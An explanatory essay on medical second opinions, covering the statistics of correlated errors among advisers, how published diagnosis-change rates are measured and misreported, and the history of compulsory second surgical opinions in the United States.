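# Medical second opinions and multiple advocacy: what they show about the value of independent counsel

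## What an independent second opinion is and when it can help

A second opinion is a second doctor's fresh judgment on a diagnosis or treatment. Patients mostly ask for one when the first doctor can't explain their complaint or the treatment isn't working. In the 1970s, American programs required a second opinion before elective surgery could be approved. Patients gained the right to one only in later decades, according to *Orthopedic surgeons' and neurologists' attitudes towards second opinions*.

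Governments also use second opinions. Vermeule (2011), in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, lists upper chambers, judicial review and Senate confirmation among the institutions that people have defended as ways of getting one. His example closest to medicine is the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the American president formal legal opinions. One deputy there drafts an opinion, and another who had no earlier part in the matter reviews it. Presidents also hear several advisers before they decide on war and diplomacy. Both the medical and the political cases are examples of plural counsel, which is advice from more than one adviser on the same decision, given separately or in a meeting.

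Medical definitions of a second opinion tend to include the word "independent". Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020), in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, require a second, independent doctor from the same field. Jahanzeb (2026), in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, describes independent guidance from another physician in the same specialty, often with the patient intending to return to the first. Neither definition specifies how independent the second doctor has to be. At the Dutch clinic that Burger and colleagues studied, patients had moved to a new hospital, but they arrived with a referral letter that included any diagnosis the earlier doctors had reached. A blinded second opinion, which a doctor gives without knowing what the first one said, is much more independent.

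A common measure of second opinions is the change rate, the share of cases in which the second opinion differs from the first. Published rates for diagnosis range from 2% to 60%, but a change rate doesn't show which doctor was right.

### Judging apart, deliberating, advocating

There are three quite different ways to use more than one adviser.

Advisers can each reach a conclusion without hearing the others, and then somebody compares or combines their answers. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, merged physicians' separate lists of possible diagnoses for online practice cases into one weighted list. The merged lists were more accurate than individual physicians, even with groups of two, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine.

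Advisers can also deliberate together, as specialists do at a tumor board, where they discuss a cancer patient and agree on advice. Discussion lets a group pool facts that no single member has. But the first confident speaker can sway everyone else, so a group of five may provide far fewer than five independent judgments.

Advisers can instead act as advocates, arguing for rival options to a decision-maker, who then chooses. Alexander George's model of multiple advocacy for presidents centres on this arrangement. Because each advocate makes the best case for one option, averaging their positions would be a mistake. Hearing them argue lets the decision-maker consider objections and alternatives that a single adviser might have left out.

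In practice, second opinions mix independent judgment with knowledge of the first opinion. For example, a doctor may read the first diagnosis in a letter and then examine the patient herself.

### Why the second adviser's errors have to differ

Suppose two doctors each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lump is cancer, correctly 80% of the time. In 100 cases, the first doctor is wrong in 20. How much the second doctor can help depends on how many of those 20 they get right.

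If the two doctors' errors are independent, the second is right in 80% of the cases the first gets wrong, the same as her overall rate. She gets 16 of those 20 cases right, so both doctors are wrong in only 4 cases out of 100. Now suppose the doctors tend to err on the same cases. The error correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 when one doctor's mistakes carry no information about the other's, and 1 when equally accurate doctors always err on the same cases. If each doctor errs with probability p, the chance that both err is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 12 cases in 100. The second doctor is now right in only 8 of the 20 cases the first gets wrong, or 40%, even though her overall accuracy is still 80%.

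| Per 100 cases | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.5 | Error correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Only the first right | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the second right | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 | 20 |

The two middle rows of the table are equal, so for every case in which the second doctor corrects the first, there is another in which she contradicts a correct answer. A patient who always followed the second doctor would still be right 80% of the time. "Rescue" therefore means that the patient has now been given the right answer, but somebody still has to recognise it. A German specialist interviewed for *Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* worried that when two opinions diverge, the patient "cannot judge who is right."

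A third opinion is the obvious remedy when two doctors disagree. Levmore points out in *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions* that a judge who breaks a tie is no more likely to be correct than the first judge was, and that the benefit comes from having two judgments on one side. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right in about 90% of cases, and the patient needs the third doctor only in the 32% of cases where the first two disagree. Levmore recommends something similar for appeal courts, in which a single judge reviews the lower court's decision and a second joins if the first wants to reverse it.

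Agreement between the first two doctors is also evidence that they are right. If each doctor is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time (64 of 68 cases). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this falls to 86%, not much better than one doctor alone. Doctors with correlated errors agree more often, but the patient should trust their agreement less.

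The same arithmetic makes change rates hard to interpret. The two doctors with an error correlation of 0.5 disagree in 16% of cases and are both wrong in 12%. Two better doctors, each right 90% of the time with independent errors, disagree in 18% of cases but are both wrong in just 1%. Someone who knew only the change rate could hardly tell the pairs apart. To do so, researchers need a reference standard, meaning an answer they treat as correct, such as an expert panel's consensus or what later follow-up revealed.

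Optimistic estimates of the value of second opinions often assume that the opinions are independent. In *When Should You Trust Your Doctor?*, Halasy and Shafrin (2021) simulated 1,000 patients whose doctors each picked a diagnosis at random on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything between 0.25 and 0.75 counted as correct. One doctor alone was wrong for 50.1% of patients. Averaging in a second opinion cut the error rate to 25.8%, and adding a third cut it to 16.0%. These gains are large because the simulation assumes that each doctor picks independently and that doctors are right on average. If the second doctor had repeated the first one's answer, the error rate would have stayed at 50.1%.

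### How many advisers a panel is really worth

For advisers who estimate a quantity, such as a probability of survival or the size of an enemy force, there is a compact way to express the loss. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as some smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their result for n advisers whose errors all correlate to the same degree:

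effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If each adviser's error has variance σ², the average of k independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/k. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for k gives k = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Error correlation | 2 advisers | 5 advisers | 10 advisers | Ceiling for any number |
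|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

However many advisers there are, if their errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth at most 1/ρ independent advisers. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) arrives at the same limit for experts who give probabilities. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand advisers are worth less than two independent ones. At 0.77, the average correlation that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports for the forecasting errors of three AI models, three advisers are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

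*Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) sets out the formula's strong assumptions: the errors follow a joint normal distribution and average zero, every adviser is equally precise, and every pair of advisers has equally correlated errors. The formula's ρ reflects the size and direction of numerical errors, so the 0.5 in the table is not quite the same as the 0.5 in the yes-or-no example.

The zero-average assumption is probably the one that fails most often in practice. If every surgeon on a panel leans toward operating, averaging their opinions won't remove that lean, and the effective number will make the panel look better than it is. The equal-precision assumption also fails. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports that pooling separate readings of X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine beat the average reader, but beat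 the best reader only when the readers were about equally skilled. A patient who knows which doctor is best may therefore do better by listening to that doctor alone.

It is also easy to put the wrong number into the formula. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts and conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. But those correlations are between the experts' judgments and don't isolate their errors. Two competent doctors will often agree simply because both are responding to the same disease.

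### Three conditions that might make errors differ

Experts make the same mistakes because they look at the same data, trained in similar places, use similar methods, and talk to each other. These causes, and what researchers know about how second opinions go wrong, point to three conditions under which consulting several advisers should work better. All three are hypotheses, and the evidence for them so far is suggestive at best.

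Independence is the most obvious thing that could make a second opinion useful. It means that the second adviser forms a judgment without knowing the first and has no reason to protect whoever gave it. In *Do First Opinions Affect Second Opinions?*, Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012) gave eight hypothetical cases to 332 Israeli doctors and told only some of them what another physician had advised. Orthopedic surgeons who heard that a colleague favoured intervening had about 1.4 times the odds of choosing more interventionist treatment themselves. Neurologists showed no significant effect. Knowing the first opinion therefore sways some doctors on some questions, at least in hypothetical cases. Loyalty to the first doctor can also affect what the second doctor reports, even after the second has reached a separate view. Jahanzeb describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists,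 in which doctors giving second opinions avoided reporting minor discrepancies to protect their relationships with the referring physicians.

The drawback of independence is that the second doctor may miss something real that the first one noticed. Vashitz and colleagues allow that weighing an earlier opinion may produce a better-informed decision. A second doctor who hasn't seen the first opinion loses that benefit unless someone compares the two opinions afterwards.

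Advisers might also need different incentives. Halasy and Shafrin imagine a 24-year-old firefighter with a disc pressing on a nerve, whose surgeon immediately offers an operation and hardly discusses alternatives. The diagnosis may be correct. But if the surgeon is paid per operation, another surgeon paid the same way may also favor surgery, while a salaried doctor has less reason to. In their model, a second opinion is useful here even if no doctor ever misdiagnoses. They add that, money aside, a doctor who has committed to a diagnosis dislikes revising it, and a new doctor has no such commitment. Different incentives are not necessarily better, however. A doctor whose pay rewards doing less may do too little, which leaves the patient with two biased opinions and the right treatment perhaps somewhere between them.

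It also matters whether the second adviser sees the raw information, meaning the slides, scans, records or intelligence reports themselves, or only another adviser's summary. A second doctor who receives only the pathologist's written report cannot discover that the pathologist misread the slide. Going back to the source can turn up something new. Benbassat (2019), in *Obtaining a second opinion is a neglected source of health care inequalities*, notes that studies have found discrepancies between two experts interpreting the same kind of imaging or tissue examination. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review of research on groups of clinicians, reports that groups made more accurate diagnoses when they had complete information than when some of it was hidden or missing. This supports the point only indirectly, because a group with missing facts is in a different position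 from an adviser with a summary.

Seeing the same original evidence makes the second adviser's opinion somewhat less independent of the first. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert weighs cues from a common set and adds some random noise. The experts' judgments correlate more strongly as their cues overlap more and they weigh them more similarly. If a blurred scan misleads the first doctor, it may well mislead the second. A second adviser who sees the original evidence can correct mistakes the first made in reading it, but mistakes that come from the evidence itself will remain until somebody orders another test or finds another source.

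### Why compare doctors with presidents' advisers

Medicine and foreign policy make up for each other's weaknesses as evidence. Medicine has many cases and sometimes a reference standard, so researchers can count how often a second opinion was right as well as how often it differed from the first. Foreign policy has only a handful of well-documented decisions, nobody can rerun them with different advisers, and historians still argue over which choices were mistakes. The idea of a second opinion also fits politics less well. Vermeule has to assume that the people giving opinions share the same goals and that their question has a true answer, but a president's advisers may disagree about the goals. Foreign policy is more useful for studying the pressure on advisers, who work for the person whose plan is under discussion and know which answer that person would like to hear. A patient's second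 doctor, often at another hospital, seldom feels this pressure as strongly.

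## Referral clinics and second-opinion services: how often the diagnosis changes

Most published figures on second opinions come from hospitals and companies that counted how often their own doctors disagreed with the doctors who gave the first opinion. The most widely quoted count comes from the Mayo Clinic, a nonprofit medical center in Rochester, Minnesota.

Van Such, Lohr, Beckman and colleagues (2017), in *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals*, reviewed the records of 286 patients whom primary-care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic in 2009 and 2010. They compared each patient's referral diagnosis with Mayo's final diagnosis and sorted the pairs into three groups.

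| Final diagnosis, compared with the referral diagnosis | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 36 | 12.6% |
| Better defined or refined | 188 | 65.7% |
| Distinctly different | 62 | 21.7% |

According to Mayo Clinic's press release, the researchers reused a group of patients from an earlier study, made up of every referral from a nurse practitioner or physician assistant and an equal number of randomly chosen referrals from physicians. The sample was therefore not a cross-section of Mayo's referrals. This probably distorted the results little, since they did not differ significantly by type of clinician. But with about 143 patients in each half, a difference of less than nine or ten percentage points would not have been statistically significant.

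Van Such and colleagues also totaled the cost of each patient's referral visit and any services at Mayo over the next 30 days. Costs were significantly higher for patients whose diagnosis was distinctly different than for patients in either of the other groups. The extra cost may reflect harder cases rather than the expense of misdiagnosis, since puzzling cases need more tests and doctors find new diagnoses through testing. The 30-day total also excludes any later savings from a better diagnosis.

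Primary-care clinicians had referred these patients, whose problems were unclear, to a specialist center. A second opinion in the strict sense comes from a second doctor in the same field. If a referral letter gives the diagnosis as abdominal pain and the specialists find gallstones, they have refined the diagnosis, but the first clinician made no mistake.

### How "refined" turned into "misdiagnosed"

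Mayo announced in a press release that as many as 88% of patients who come for a second opinion go home with "a new or refined diagnosis". The exact share was 250 of 286, or 87.4%. Of those 250 patients, three-quarters had a refined diagnosis and a quarter had a new one. The release also treated the comparison as a measure of diagnostic error, which assumes that the first clinician was wrong whenever the two diagnoses differed. James Naessens, who led the research, was more careful in his quote, saying that more than one in five referral patients "may be" incorrectly diagnosed.

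On its web page for a one-minute broadcast about the study, Mayo Clinic wrote that more than one in five patients "referred for a second opinion, may have been incorrectly diagnosed". In the script it supplied for the same broadcast, Mayo Clinic (2017) wrote, "More than one in five patients is incorrectly diagnosed by their health care provider". The script omits both the "may" and the referral, so a viewer would naturally take this as a claim about ordinary visits to the doctor.

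Newspapers and trade outlets varied in how closely they kept to what the researchers had measured. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed, study says* repeats "misdiagnosed" in its opening sentence, though further down Naessens warns readers not to expect a 20% error rate every time they see a doctor. HospiMedica's *Second Opinions Reveal Extent of Diagnostic Error* (2017) reports the 88% figure under that headline. HealthDay's *Second opinion yields different diagnosis for 1 in 5 patients* keeps to the measured result, as does the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, whose summary of the Mayo study reports only that the diagnosis "differed substantially" in about a fifth of cases.

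### A company that sends the file to a specialist

Best Doctors, Inc. ran a much larger program, through which American employees could request a free second opinion as a benefit. *Evaluation of outcomes from a national patient-initiated second-opinion program* (Meyer, Singh and Graber, 2015) examined 6,791 of its cases from 2011 and 2012. About 41% of patients wanted help choosing a treatment, and about 35% had concerns about the diagnosis.

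Staff asked why the patient wanted a second opinion and obtained the complete medical records. A physician then summarized the case, picked out the important unresolved questions and sent everything to a specialist. The specialist's assessment went to the patient, who could take it to her own doctor. Afterwards, nurses classified each opinion as confirming, clarifying or changing the original diagnosis and treatment, and physicians estimated how much difference it made.

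The specialists gave independent assessments, but they were probably not blinded to the first doctor's diagnosis, which complete records would normally include. Another physician had also already decided what the open questions were.

The diagnosis changed in 14.8% of cases and the treatment in 37.4%. Both changed in 10.6%, so at least one of the two changed for about 42% of patients. The physicians judged that the second opinion had a moderate or major effect on the diagnosis in 20.9% of cases. This share is larger than the share of diagnoses that changed, so they must have thought some of the clarifications were important too.

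The study could not establish which opinion was right, and Meyer and colleagues called for further evaluation of whether the changes reduce errors. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality wrote in its summary of their study, "It is not clear how often the second opinions were correct". Only 61% of the patients who answered a survey planned to follow the new recommendation, so even an accurate second opinion would often have gone unused.

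### Why published rates run from 5% to 69%

Three reviews have collected change rates from studies like these. Payne, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Patient-Initiated Second Opinions*, screened 1,342 abstracts and found only seven articles with data on agreement between the two doctors. Second opinions typically confirmed the first, but between 10% and 62% brought a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, found 17 studies with agreement data. They cite only two for changes of diagnosis alone, one of them the Best Doctors study, with rates of 13% to 15%. Changes in both diagnosis and treatment ranged from 11% to 56%. Jahanzeb's 2026 review, which was not systematic and covers only cancer, gives a range of 5% to 69%.

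The rates vary mainly because researchers count different things. Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, used a strict definition. They studied 120 patients who came to Memorial Sloan Kettering, a large cancer center in New York, and counted a new diagnosis only if it led to a change in treatment that was expected to affect how ill the patient would be or how long she would live. Thirteen patients, or 11%, met this definition. The Mayo press release counted both refined and replaced diagnoses and reported 88%. Counts of treatment changes depend just as much on what is included. At the Dutch clinic that Burger and colleagues studied, 56% of patients received a new or altered treatment, but for more than a quarter of those patients it included vitamin or iron supplements.

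The choice of denominator can double the reported rate of serious discrepancies. Greenfield and colleagues report that discrepancies between first and second opinions had a potentially major impact in up to 58% of lung cancer cases. That figure comes from a Dutch study of 188 patients by Schook and colleagues, which found 91 discrepancies, 53 of them potentially serious. The 58% is therefore a share of the discrepancies. Jahanzeb divides the same 53 by all 188 patients and gets 28%.

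Burger and colleagues report a new diagnosis in 13% of 173 patients, but 21 of these 23 patients had arrived without any diagnosis. Among the 26 who already had one, the second doctor replaced it in two cases. Another six of the 26 ended up with no definite diagnosis. The 13% doesn't include them, although losing a diagnosis is surely a change.

Some of the variation is real, because the patients and their illnesses differ. Best Doctors used the same procedure for everybody, yet the diagnosis changed for 5.1% of its cancer and blood patients, compared with 14.8% overall. Orthopedics seems to produce far more disagreement. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* (Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues, 2020) examined Medexo, a company whose specialists judge cases from records and scans without meeting the patient. The study counted a disagreement only when the two doctors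 recommended different broad categories of treatment, such as physiotherapy and knee surgery. Even so, the specialists did not confirm 64.8% of the original recommendations overall and 81.5% of those for shoulders.

Health systems also differ in who can get a second opinion and from whom. The Dutch patients had a legal right to one, their basic insurance paid for it, and the second doctor worked at the same level of care as the first. Mayo's patients had moved from primary care to a famous referral center. These differences make similar rates unlikely. Small samples also add noise. Of the 33 studies in Greenfield and colleagues' review, 23 had fewer than 500 participants and six had fewer than 100.

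| Study | Patients | What counted as a change | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Such and colleagues | 286 | Distinctly different diagnosis | 21.7% | not reported |
| Meyer and colleagues | 6,791 | Change as classified by nurses | 14.8% | 37.4% |
| Burger and colleagues | 173 | New diagnosis; new or altered treatment | 13% | 56% |
| Weyerstraß and colleagues | 1,414 | Different category of treatment | not reported | 64.8% |
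| Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues | 120 | Change expected to help the patient | 11% | 35% |

### Why a change is not yet a correction

The studies are weak and leave plenty of room for bias. Greenfield and colleagues found that all 33 in their review were observational and had no control patients. Only 11 adjusted for other factors that might explain the results, and none considered whether second opinions had unintended consequences.

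Doctors refer the cases they are unsure about. Naessens told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Mayo patients differed from the general population because their conditions were serious enough to merit another look. The same article cites an estimate that about 5% of adults who seek outpatient care receive a wrong diagnosis each year. Mayo's doctors replaced the diagnosis at about four times that rate. Doubt seems to affect how often the diagnosis changes even within a single disease. Jahanzeb cites a study by Chan and Epstein of 684 prostate cancer patients, in which the diagnosis changed in 41.4% of cases when a urologist asked for the second opinion and in 25.0% when the patient did. Presumably urologists are better than patients at telling which cases are doubtful.

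Referral data also leave out some errors, because a doctor who is confident and wrong has no reason to refer the patient. Naessens worried about these patients too. The rate at which diagnoses change among referred patients therefore can't be converted into an error rate for doctors in general.

Patients who seek second opinions themselves also tend to have more education and higher incomes, and many are already unhappy with their first doctor. It is hard to know how this affects the rate of changed diagnoses, because patients who mainly want reassurance may lower it and those whose treatment has failed may raise it. Patients with vague symptoms can make second opinions look less useful than they are for everyone else. In the Dutch clinic, 85% of patients arrived without a diagnosis, and Payne and colleagues found that 90% of patients with poorly defined conditions remained undiagnosed after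 a second opinion.

The second doctor also has the advantage of more time and more tests. In Burger and colleagues' study, the typical patient waited 97 days between last seeing the old doctor and first seeing the new one. When the clinic reached a diagnosis, it typically took another 64 days. An illness can become much easier to recognise over five months. The clinic also ordered many scans, endoscopies and tissue tests, and no more than about a third of them repeated earlier ones. The first doctor might have reached the same diagnosis with the same evidence.

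Only the Memorial Sloan Kettering results let readers separate new judgment from new evidence. Of the 13 meaningful changes in diagnosis, nine came from reviewing existing scans and test results, and four from a new biopsy or physical examination. This modestly supports giving a second adviser the raw information, since the specialists could hardly have made those nine changes from a summary of the first doctor's conclusions.

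Even if both doctors had equal evidence, someone would still have to establish that the second opinion was correct. Van Such and colleagues compared the referral diagnosis with Mayo's "final" diagnosis, meaning the last one the patient received there. Isabel Healthcare's *Doctors can ask for help* (2017), a blog post from a company that sells diagnostic software, quotes the physician Michael Joyce objecting that Mayo had not followed up its patients to check whether that diagnosis was right. Mark Graber, one of the researchers behind the Best Doctors study, accepted the criticism and called the patients "a very select population", but still thought the data were good. Given their training and equipment, Mayo's doctors were probably right more often than the referring clinicians, but the study can't show how much more often.

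The last problem is that hospitals often evaluate their own services. Roth, in *Cleveland Clinic's Virtual Second Opinion Program Changes Medical Treatment*, reports the hospital's own figures for its online service, which changed the treatment in 72% of cases and the diagnosis in 28%, and presents them as justifying the growth of the second-opinion market. At Stanford, Shah, Shi and colleagues (2025) evaluated a similar service in *Virtual Second-Opinion Delivery for Oncology Patients*. Its doctors recommended at least a minor change for more than half of 657 cancer patients, according to Cancer Today. A hospital that offers second opinions has an interest in reporting high rates of change, and a doctor with nothing to add may feel some pressure to suggest a small change.

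Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues took this problem more seriously than most. Two of the hospital's physicians reviewed the records for each type of cancer, and no reviewer judged a case in which they had given the second opinion. The team tightened its definitions after the first few cases so that reviewers would not exaggerate the hospital's contribution. The reviewers expected the second opinion to leave 42 patients better off and two worse off, and to make no difference for the other 76. One of the two patients expected to be worse off had a tumor that bled while treatment waited for the second opinion.

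The two reviewers judged separately and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of about 0.95. But the researchers concede that this may only reflect the similar habits of doctors at one hospital, and they name "institutional confirmation bias" as a limitation. Reviewers who tend to make the same errors are a weak check on each other, and these two were also colleagues of the doctors they were judging.

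### What a change rate means in 1,000 cases

If a doctor makes 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses and is right 80% of the time, she gets 800 right and 200 wrong. A second doctor who is equally accurate, and whose errors are independent of hers, would change 320 of those diagnoses, or 32%. He would correct 160 of her mistakes but introduce 160 new ones, so the number of correct diagnoses would still be 800.

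If a doctor who is right 90% of the time takes his place, she corrects 180 mistakes and introduces 80, a net reduction of 100 errors. She changes 260 diagnoses, or 26%, which is a lower rate than his even though she is more accurate.

| Second doctor's accuracy | Diagnoses changed | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 400 | −300 |
| 70% | 380 | 140 | 240 | −100 |
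| 80% | 320 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 90% | 260 | 180 | 80 | 100 |
| 100% | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The share of diagnoses a second doctor changes doesn't show how accurate that doctor is. A doctor who tossed a coin to decide whether to change each diagnosis would change half of them and do enormous harm. If 20% of first diagnoses were wrong, a perfect second doctor would change only those 20%, which is close to the share of Mayo's patients whose diagnosis came out distinctly different. A mediocre second doctor whose errors overlap with the first doctor's can produce a similar rate.

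The net benefit of always following the second doctor is the number of cases the second doctor gets right minus the number the first gets right. The overlap between their errors doesn't affect this difference, because the cases both get right cancel out. None of these studies measured both doctors' accuracy on the same patients, so they can't show whether a second-opinion service reduces errors for patients who always follow it.

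The example is simpler than medicine in two ways. First, if the first doctor is wrong more often than right, as may happen with the hardest referrals, the pattern in the table reverses and better second doctors change more diagnoses. Second, the example allows only two possible answers, while most diagnoses have more. The two equally good doctors are both wrong in 40 of the 1,000 cases, and if they name different diseases, a clinic will count those cases as changes too, although both diagnoses are wrong.

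Memorial Sloan Kettering's reviewers found 42 patients better off and two worse off, a ratio of 21 to 1. In the table, the example doctor who is right 90% of the time corrects little more than two errors for each one she introduces. She would have to be right nearly 99% of the time to reach 21 to 1. Treatment plans aren't yes-or-no questions, so the comparison is inexact, and specialists at a leading cancer center may be that much better than the doctors whose plans they revise. But reviewers who share their colleagues' views about good treatment would tend to produce a ratio this lopsided even if the specialists were only slightly better.

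## Required second opinions before surgery

From the 1970s, some American unions, insurers and states sent all patients to a second surgeon if their doctor had recommended certain elective operations, meaning ones that can wait. This removes much of the selection bias found in referral clinics, which mostly see patients whose cases are already in doubt. The programs usually reported a nonconfirmation rate, the share of recommended operations that the second surgeon did not endorse.

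The first national program began in New York in 1972, according to *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. Eugene McCarthy, a doctor at Cornell's medical center, ran it with a union benefit fund. McCarthy and Widmer reported on 1,356 union members in *Effects of Screening by Consultants on Recommended Elective Surgical Procedures* (1974). The second surgeons did not confirm about 24% of the recommendations for surgery.

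Few people sought a second opinion when it was optional. Medicare, the federal insurance for older Americans, tried offering free ones in New York and Michigan. In New York, 1,763 patients accepted in a year when 142,000 had surgery. In Michigan, 116 did, compared with about 44,000 operations. These figures come from testimony in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Unnecessary Surgery* (1985), the record of a hearing on whether Medicare should make second opinions compulsory. Patients seem to have worried about offending their doctors. McCarthy testified that even in compulsory programs, at least half of patients asked the organisers not to tell their own physician. A chemical company's vice president said union leaders had told him that employees found it easier to ask for a second opinion if their insurance required one.

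Insurers and states therefore moved to compulsory programs. Massachusetts introduced one in the 1970s for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. At the insurer Aetna, the number of employers whose plans required a second opinion rose from 15 in mid-1983 to 3,164 by early 1985. McCarthy estimated that such plans covered 15 to 20 million Americans by then.

The patient usually had to get a second opinion but did not have to follow it. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Second opinion program for elective surgical procedures*, Medicaid refused to pay the hospital if the patient skipped the second opinion. Otherwise, Medicaid paid regardless of what the second surgeon advised.

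### What counts as a nonconfirmation

New York City's program for its own employees had a nonconfirmation rate of 25%, close to McCarthy and Widmer's. But when researchers read the consultants' comments, they found that the consultants had firmly rejected only 8% of the recommendations and had been less definite about the other 17%. Treating all 25% as needless surgery would give a figure about three times the rate of firm rejection.

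| Program | How patients came to it | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and Widmer, 1974 | Union members | about 24% |
| New York City employees | Employee program | 25% (8% firmly rejected) |
| McCarthy's programs, as of 1985 | Required | 14–18% |
| Michigan car workers, 1975–1982 | Own choice | 30% |
| Medicaid in eight states, around 1990 | Required | 0.6–10.6% |
| Medexo, Germany, 2011–2016 | Own choice or insurer's advice | 65% |

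The two highest rates come from voluntary programs, presumably because patients who doubt their surgeon are more likely to seek another opinion. The rate also depends heavily on which operations a program covers. The chemical company's vice president told the senators that a program covering all surgery would find disagreement in about 10% of cases. At Owens-Illinois, a manufacturer that required second opinions for 13 procedures, the rate was about 50% for varicose veins, 40% for breast and back surgery, and 10% to 20% for hysterectomies and gallbladder operations. An insurer could therefore raise its nonconfirmation rate by choosing operations that surgeons often disagree about.

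### Who earns money from the operation

A second surgeon who may take over the operation has the same financial reason to recommend it as the first surgeon. Staff of the Senate Special Committee on Aging cited Colorado research suggesting that money affects how much surgery doctors do. After Medicare cut its payment rates there, surgical procedures per patient rose 1.4% for each 10% cut. Doctors were apparently making up lost income, so the research doesn't show that higher fees also lead to more surgery.

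At the hearing, the president of the American Association of Retired Persons supported compulsory second opinions if several conditions were met, including that the second doctor have no financial involvement with the first and not be allowed to perform the surgery.

New Jersey wrote two rules to discourage doctors who give second opinions from performing the surgery themselves. In the New Jersey Revised Statutes, *Physicians furnishing opinion and performing surgical procedure; payment* (2019) contains a 1979 provision that lets a program refuse to pay for the second opinion if the same doctor then operates. This is a weak deterrent, because the surgeon loses a consultation fee but gains a much larger surgical fee. The state's Medicaid rule, in the New Jersey Administrative Code, is stricter and requires the second doctor to agree not to operate on the patient. The doctor may refer the patient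 to another surgeon only if the patient asks, and only to one with whom the doctor has no financial involvement.

By 1990, 14 states had compulsory second-opinion programs for Medicaid patients. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs* found that seven of them barred the second doctor from performing the surgery, six allowed it, and one had no policy. Eleven restricted business ties between the two doctors. Colorado, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey had the strictest rules overall, and Missouri and Tennessee had none.

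The evidence is mixed on whether second doctors object to surgery more often when they are barred from performing it. Of the eight states that reported nonconfirmation rates, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey had such a bar and were all among the five highest, as one would expect if surgeons object more freely when they can't gain from the operation. But Colorado was just as strict and had one of the lowest rates.

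Payment rules separate the high and low rates more cleanly. The five states with the highest rates all paid for the operation even if the second doctor objected, while the three with the lowest did not. A consultant may hesitate to object if the patient would then lose coverage for the operation. First surgeons in the three low-rate states may also have avoided recommending operations that might not be paid for. With only eight states and two rules that both plausibly matter, these figures can't show what effect the bar on operating had.

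Without such a bar, a second opinion can lead to more surgery. Jahanzeb describes a survey of 238 American men with prostate cancer and their urologists, in which recommendations for surgery rose from 71% at the first opinion to 91% at the second. The increase included men with low-risk disease, and the urologists also suggested fewer treatment options the second time. Urologists perform this surgery, so the financial incentive may partly explain the increase. But men who already lean toward surgery may be the most likely to consult another surgeon, and some may only have been choosing who would operate.

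Doctors who don't operate also have biases. Thomas Graboys, a Harvard heart specialist, told the hearing that his group had advised 85 of 100 patients against a recommended bypass operation. The group went on to treat most of them with drugs. Barring the second surgeon from operating removes one financial interest in the answer, but it doesn't change a doctor's belief in the kind of treatment he provides.

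### When both surgeons follow the same fashion

Larry Penberthy, an engineer and mountain climber from Seattle, told the senators that a cardiologist had practically ordered him to have a heart bypass within ten days. He consulted several more doctors, and according to him, five of the six missed the well-developed natural bypasses around his blocked arteries, which were visible on the films of his heart. One doctor, who had not looked at the films, recommended a different procedure he had just heard about in a lecture, but backed down after Penberthy wrote to him explaining why it was a bad idea.

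Penberthy warned that the second doctor might be "a man who is of the same fad" or even the first doctor's working partner, as had happened to him. A ban on business ties between the two doctors would rule out a partner, but not a doctor who follows the same fad.

He was hardly a typical patient. All three patients who testified had avoided surgery and were glad of it, and the committee heard from nobody who regretted declining an operation on a second surgeon's advice. It had broader evidence that surgery follows local custom. Its staff reported that rates of hernia repair varied by as much as 380% between regions of Massachusetts, which differences in patients' health could hardly explain. If surgeons in a town tend to favor an operation, a second surgeon from the same town will probably recommend it too.

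When the surgeon Ira Rutkow surveyed other surgeons about when they would operate, they disagreed with one another and, when he asked again later, with their own earlier answers. Some nonconfirmations must therefore be noise. If a surgeon would withdraw one recommendation in ten on seeing the same case again, her nonconfirmation rate would be 10% even if she gave the second opinions herself.

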